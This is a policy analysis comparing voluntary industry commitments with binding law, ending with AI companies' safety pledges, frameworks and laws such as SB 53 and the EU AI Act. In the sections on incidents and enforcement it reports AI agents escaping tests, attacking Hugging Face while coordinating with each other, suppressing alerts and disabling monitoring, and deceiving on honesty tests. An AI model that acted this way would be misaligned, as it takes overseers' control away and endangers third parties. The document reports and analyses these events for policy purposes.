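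Carmakers may get more time to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule, FMVSS 127. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the industry's trade group sued in January 2025 and that the court has put the case on hold. The group argues that the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake unpredictably, according to a Reuters story carried by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, this is only a proposal, and the public has 60 days to comment once it is officially published.

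NHTSA explains the delay by saying that cars from the 2025 model year still can't consistently avoid crashes at high speed or in poor light. In 2024 it justified the rule partly by pointing out that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid crashes in tests harder than the existing ones. Both statements could be true, because a rule has to work for every model on sale, not only the better ones. Carmakers can't sell cars that fail to meet the rule, an outcome that worries the agency, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Safety advocates quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, call the delay unnecessary and find it odd that the same government department is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

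The pledge delivered weaker protection at least six years before the rule will deliver stronger protection. Suppose, for illustration, that the pledge prevents 40% of the relevant crashes in new cars from 2023, and the rule would prevent 80% from 2029. By 2035 either one alone would have prevented the same number of crashes, and after that the rule would be ahead. Having the pledge first and then the rule is better than either alone, unless the pledge delays the rule. With these numbers, a six-year delay would cancel out the pledge's entire benefit.

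It's unclear whether the pledge delayed the rule. NHTSA said in 2016 that its regulatory work would continue, but it finished a rule only after Congress told it to.

The rule doesn't explain why today's cars have automatic emergency brakes, except perhaps where carmakers have started to design for it. The pledge doesn't fully explain it either. Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla had reached 95% of their vehicles by 2019, and some companies would probably have fitted the brakes without a pledge. But NHTSA notes that earlier technologies, stability control and rear-view cameras, reached only about 70% of vehicles while they were part of its safety ratings and not yet compulsory. This suggests that the pledge put the brakes in more cars than ratings alone would have.

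### What the four cases share and where they differ

| | Result of the voluntary measure | Cost of falling short under the law | Main doubt about the law's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **EU cars** | Missed the target | A payment that grows with the excess emissions | Gains before 2020 were mostly in the laboratory |
| **UK sugar** | Foods fell far short, milk-based drinks beat their goal | A levy on each litre | Drinks are easier to change than foods |
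| **Power grid** | Some companies ignored the standards | Financial penalties | Large blackouts are too rare to count |
| **Automatic braking** | Met the target | The car can't go on sale | The rule isn't yet in force |

In every case, companies responded to what somebody measured, whether or not a law required it. Carmakers fitted brakes that could pass an easy test at 25 mph, much as European carmakers designed cars to pass an easy emissions test. A binding target made the choice of measure more important, because companies had money at stake and more reason to look for loopholes. But governments could correct a bad measure by law, and the EU eventually did.

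Voluntary measures also made some of the laws easier to write. Congress could make the grid standards mandatory because the industry had already written them, and NHTSA based its braking rule partly on tests of cars that companies were already selling. DuPont's voluntary phase-out of CFCs had a similar effect.

The cases differ most in what companies had to give up to follow the voluntary measure. Automatic brakes add to the price of a car, but they also help to sell it. A biscuit maker that cuts sugar may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and a utility that spends more on reliability also protects the customers of neighbouring utilities. The braking pledge succeeded where companies had the most to gain from keeping it. Responsible Care's better record on accidents than on pollution fits this pattern.

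The cases also differ in how much harm one careless company can do. If 5% of new cars lack automatic brakes, the other 95% are still safer, and a few sugary drinks don't undo the improvement in the rest. On the grid, a few companies that ignored the rules could black out the customers of utilities that followed them. A voluntary scheme that 95% of companies comply with could therefore work for cars and still fail to protect the grid.

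## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary safety commitments, ignored a few and rewritten several of the most demanding ones. Many others are too vague or too hard to observe for outsiders to tell whether they have been kept. The leading US developers have the best record, and in the second half of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back, somewhat to their own disadvantage.

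A company can break a safety commitment, change it, or make it too vague to test. Critics often treat all three as broken promises, but they call for different remedies. A penalty can deter a company from breaking a commitment, but it does little good if the company can change the commitment first or if nobody knows what would count as breaking it.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

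The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models can and can't do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

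The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, a company could have released a model slightly less powerful than GPT-4 without testing it. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items based on the wording of the pledges, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence published by the companies themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each item that its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

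The average company scored 53%, and none met every item.

| Score | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 47% | Palantir |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 40% | Scale AI |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

(The paper's text gives lower scores for Palantir and Scale AI, but its item-by-item results add up to the figures here.)

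Results also varied a lot between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score is misleading because many companies got full credit for marking content even though they make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

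Companies tended to do well on items that required little extra effort. All 16 described what their models can do, as companies normally do when selling a product. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information, through agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk named in the pledge. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

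The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is scored zero in the lower average and given full marks in the higher one. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has a good reason to hide the details from thieves. Some companies develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

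The scoring was generous in other places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The pledge didn't define what protecting children means, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even where the company's other conduct worked against that goal.

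The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. Part of that gap comes from the scoring method, because forum membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks. The study can't show whether the pledges changed anything, since it doesn't measure what the companies would have done without them.

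The study is therefore better evidence that the pledges were hard to test than that companies broke them. Companies could also interpret loosely worded pledges in their own favor. Salesforce, for example, counted its rewards for people who report security flaws as compliance, without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims, but the White House had not set up an official process for rejecting them.

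### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had also made the White House pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu.ai, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

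At the core of the Seoul commitments is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do on finding them. It's easier to check whether a company has a framework than whether it has "advanced privacy", so the Seoul commitments allow a clearer verdict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the companies that signed. By June 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu.ai, had none. Those two are the clearest examples of companies not doing what they promised. (Alibaba and DeepSeek had no framework either, but they hadn't signed.)

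The five frameworks are only partly the result of a voluntary promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached.

### Grading the frameworks

The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using the US scale from A+ to F, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

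| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | D |
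| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The overall grade also covers current harms, where Anthropic did best with a B-, and plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, where no company scored above a D+.

The institute's politics affect what its index measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another covers the company's stance on AI safety laws, so a company that thinks new AI laws are a mistake will lose some marks for saying so. One of the seven experts runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These are small parts of the index, and they can't explain why Mistral has no framework.

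The grades also measure safety practices, and a company can have poor practices without breaking any promise, as with DeepSeek's F for its framework. The institute could not verify what companies told it, so it had to assume their official reports were true. Like Wang and colleagues, it often couldn't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure.

The reviewers found that companies' frameworks rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so it's unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. xAI has thresholds but no procedure connecting them to decisions about releasing a model. A framework like this promises too little to test, because a company could follow it exactly and still release almost anything.

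### How Anthropic withdrew its guarantee

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. It implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its progress outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, according to an early version quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise didn't depend on what other companies were doing.

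Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that guarantee. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a similar one. It would pause only if it believed it was ahead of its competitors. One Future of Life Institute reviewer described this as a change from committing to pause to committing to consider pausing, depending on competitors.

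In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models, with provisions for outside review. It also separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

The company gave two main reasons. One was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would no longer be able to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The other was that governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. By 2026 they were putting competitiveness and growth first, and safety had won little support at the federal level.

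There is a serious argument against pausing alone. If several companies have similar models, stopping one of them doesn't remove the danger, and open-weight models are only months behind. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. An unconditional promise was valuable partly because it might persuade others to make one, and it did have some influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks, and legislators in California and New York later wrote the idea into law.

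People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replies that people relied on the promises and that breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the old policy.

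Karnofsky seems to be right about the text, so the company changed its promise rather than breaking it. But that exit made the promise much less valuable. Pressure from competitors is the main reason a company would want to skip a pause, so a promise that lets it do so under that pressure fails when the public most needs it.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. If four companies each promise to pause only when the other three do, all four can keep their promises without anyone pausing. The calls for a slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI made in the first half of 2026 have the same problem, because they depended on companies in several countries stopping together under terms that all could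 verify. Neither company defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

Frequent revisions also make it hard to hold a company to its framework. Anthropic was on version 3.4 of its framework by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

Competition didn't weaken every voluntary limit. While Anthropic was revising its policy and giving up its guarantee to pause, the US Defense Department threatened to cancel the company's contracts unless it accepted new terms for military use. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

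### Pauses in 2026

Some of the best evidence in the companies' favour is what they did after these revisions. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns.

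After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said it would slow down when its safeguards needed time to catch up. Its later pauses suggest that it meant this. They delayed its work while competitors were free to continue, and Anthropic had argued that a company shouldn't have to promise to accept such delays.

But neither training pause lasted longer than about two weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for six months. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when the danger was over. And a company whose models keep getting onto the internet has its own reasons to stop and fix the problem, including the risk of lawsuits and government orders.

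Anthropic has since held back models too. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is less than the old policy promised, because a company can keep training a model that it doesn't release. Still, nine months after giving up its guarantee to pause training, Anthropic was restraining itself at the risk of losing sales.

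In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. He thinks it's possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody could test this promise, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### Incident reports and outside reviews

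Companies have also published embarrassing information about themselves. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four break-ins by its models during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed escapes from tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI even explained how its AI agents had coordinated with each other (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

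These reports help other developers avoid the same mistakes and give legislators information they can use. But they can't show how many incidents went unreported. A company can only report what it notices, and OpenAI was slow to notice its own part in the July attack.

Outside reviewers can catch some of what a company misses or plays down. The evaluator METR got access to Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of this speedup to AI's help with the research.

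METR also concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated this acceleration. Risk reports are a large part of what Anthropic offered when it withdrew its guarantee to pause, so an understated one is a weakness in the new policy. However, the public knows about the problem because Anthropic gave METR access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up their own research. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on that evidence.

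Anthropic has since gone further and begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei describes this as a commitment Anthropic made voluntarily, without waiting for others. The arrangement should make the company's other promises easier to test, though Anthropic could end it.

Reviews as thorough as METR's are still unusual. In the summer, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid their outside testers. OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff sometimes used a model widely for a while before external testing finished. Testing at that point is too late if the main danger is a model that attacks other systems from inside the company, as happened in July.

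### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's second training pause, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

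The accord sets out four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
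- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

Some of the accord repeats promises companies made in 2023, such as testing for cyber and biological risks. The outside auditor and the board committee go further than those pledges, and the concern about models that hack other systems clearly reflects the events of that summer. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, whereas the 2023 pledges included public reporting.

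It also has no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance, as the National Law Review points out. It doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, who can still do a good job but has a reason to avoid upsetting the client.

Experts quoted by NPR disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much, since hacking incidents like the summer's will get more serious as models improve.

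The accord also had only a weak threat of legislation behind it. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time", but on the day of the signing Trump promised neither to limit AI development nor to support calls for guardrails. Companies that expect no law have less to lose by doing the minimum, though they could still face public anger after another accident.

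The accord originally had no deadlines, but officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

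These dates make the accord easier to test than the 2023 pledges. In January it should be possible to check whether each company has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will clearly have broken its promise. It will be much harder to find out whether the controls work, because the companies write the minimum standards themselves and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

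## What do binding rules for advanced AI add, and what do they cost?

So far, binding rules have mostly added a penalty for breaking safety promises that AI companies write themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both work this way, and their fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. The European Union's AI Act goes further, but officials could not enforce it against general-purpose models until August 2026. The state laws probably cost the companies little, partly because legislators removed the most demanding parts before passing them.

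### What the laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on what it calls large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects its model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report critical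 safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must not make misleading statements about these risks or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It copies much of SB 53, and a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The laws differ mostly in how the state supervises companies. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay the office's running costs. The office can also write further reporting rules.

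The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the US laws do, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. The code covers risks that the US laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. The fines in the last column come from The Next Web's reporting in August 2026.

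| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| **Models covered** | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office |
| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
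| **Outside testing** | Optional | Optional | Optional in the Act; the code asks for it, with exceptions |
| **Enforcer** | State attorney general | State attorney general and the new office | European Commission |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which neither state law allows.

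### A legal duty to keep your own promises

SB 53 does not specify how safe a model has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company with a weak framework still complies if the framework covers the subjects the law lists and the company follows it.

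In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. SB 53 wasn't in force then. If xAI did the same today, the attorney general could ask a court to fine it up to $1 million. But xAI could also raise its limit to 75% before the release, and the law would require only that it publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

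A penalty for breaking promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher finds this document much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines levels of risk but doesn't tie any binding safeguards to them. The guarantee to pause training, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026, was in the voluntary policy, which the public can't enforce. A more charitable reading of the gap between the two documents is that a company will set itself ambitious goals only if it can miss one without breaking the law.

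Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the committee's analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The last change mattered within a year, when Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026. The final text requires a company to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack injured nobody and seems to have done far less than $1 billion of damage, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it.

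The law covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. In October OpenAI reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is closer to what the law describes. But incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

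Even a weak law adds something to a pledge. Two companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published a framework, and a large developer that failed to publish one in California would face a fine. A company also can't secretly weaken the framework the law requires, and its safety staff have some protection if they report that it is breaking the rules. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits from the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). But Gallagher doubts that audits against an undemanding framework will achieve much, and experience with certifying chemical companies supports that view.

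### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model, and that OpenAI hadn't fully applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company was "confident in our compliance" with the law (Nolan, 2026).

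Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. But only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and no independent body settles such disputes before a model goes on sale. A company that writes its own rule can word it loosely, which makes a breach hard to prove.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but apparently under older laws. The claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count comes from OpenAI's own reports, and not all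 of the incidents were attacks. California wants a court to order changes at the company, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published its findings. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the suit's claims.

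The case bears on who should pay for protection. In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist argued for building resilience across society, which they compared to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. California Attorney General Bonta in effect replies in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI's comparison partly supports Bonta, because governments made seat belts compulsory and put duties on carmakers as well as drivers.

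The suit shows that existing law can sometimes cover conduct that an AI statute misses. It also lets a state enforce voluntary promises, since part of the case is that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it ran its tests. But a lawsuit comes after the accident and may take years. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and said in November that the company still hadn't answered detailed questions about the other incidents.

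Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both developers had disclosed escapes by their models. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

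Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover this conduct. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the escapes happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this phrase normally means a planned trial, and OpenAI never intended its models to reach Hugging Face. The argument is weaker for a model already on the market. CBS News reports that OpenAI hadn't released one of the two models in the July attack, which suggests that people could already use the other.

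If the lawyers are right, the EU's law has a serious gap, because a model can attack other systems before anyone sells it. SB 53 is broader in this respect, since it requires companies to assess the risks of models they use only internally.

New York has not yet enforced its AI law, but it is preparing to. It has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

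### Mandatory review in Congress

No federal law makes a developer submit a frontier model for review before release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before they deploy an advanced model. It would set fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refuse. By the end of September 2026 other members had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). Congress has passed none of these bills, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

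The White House briefly considered mandatory review after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked about a process in which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June made testing voluntary. CSIS reports that the federal testing centre has agreements to examine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

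Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is much weaker than the power to block releases that Amodei had proposed that summer. Safety advocates said the draft was also weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

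Federal preemption could leave the public with less protection than it has now. In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The White House's recommendations of March 2026 again called for overriding state laws, and Gallagher points out that they proposed no federal duty to have a safety framework or an independent check. By contrast, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress in September to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

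### Why a careful company might want a penalty

Competition can lead companies to skip safeguards that they would all prefer to have. Suppose two AI firms earn 10 each, and a safeguard costs 2. A firm that skips it can release its model sooner and take 3 in earnings from a rival that uses it. But each firm that skips the safeguard also makes an accident more likely, which costs both firms 4 each on average because customers lose trust in the industry.

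| What one firm earns | Its rival adopts the safeguard | Its rival skips it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The firm adopts the safeguard** | 8 | 1 |
| **The firm skips it** | 9 | 2 |

If both firms adopt the safeguard, each earns 10 − 2 = 8. If both skip it, the two skips reduce each firm's earnings to 10 − 8 = 2. But each firm earns more by skipping, whatever its rival does. It earns 9 instead of 8 if the rival adopts the safeguard, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival skips it. Both therefore skip it and earn 2, although both would prefer 8.

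An expected penalty above 1 reverses this. With an expected penalty of 1.5, for example, a firm facing a careful rival would earn 7.5 by skipping the safeguard and 8 by adopting it. If the regulator misses some breaches, the fine itself has to be larger than the expected penalty. If it detects one in four, the fine must exceed 4.

Actual fines look small next to these numbers. If each unit is $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the firm, but California's limit is $1 million per violation. If the 10 were a firm's worldwide revenue, the EU's 3% would come to 0.3, which is too little to deter a skip even if the regulator were certain to detect it. The Commission can also keep a model off the market, which could cost the firm much more and is probably the better deterrent.

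The example leaves out several things, and some of them weaken the case for a penalty. A firm that skips the safeguard saves 2, takes 3 from its rival and expects to lose 4 in accidents, for a net gain of 1. If it expected to lose more than 5, it would adopt the safeguard without a law. Customers who paid extra for a safer model would have the same effect. Firms also compete for years rather than once, so each might keep its safeguards as long as the other did. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026 without being legally required to.

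The example also leaves out the external costs of an accident, and including them would strengthen the case for requiring the safeguard. It assumes that the safeguard works and that a regulator can tell whether a firm has adopted it. Fines for missing documents wouldn't change the result, because a firm could file every document and still skip the safeguard.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

The two firms could also escape the race by agreeing to adopt the safeguard together, but competition law makes some such agreements risky. The US Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models closely resembles an agreement to limit supply.

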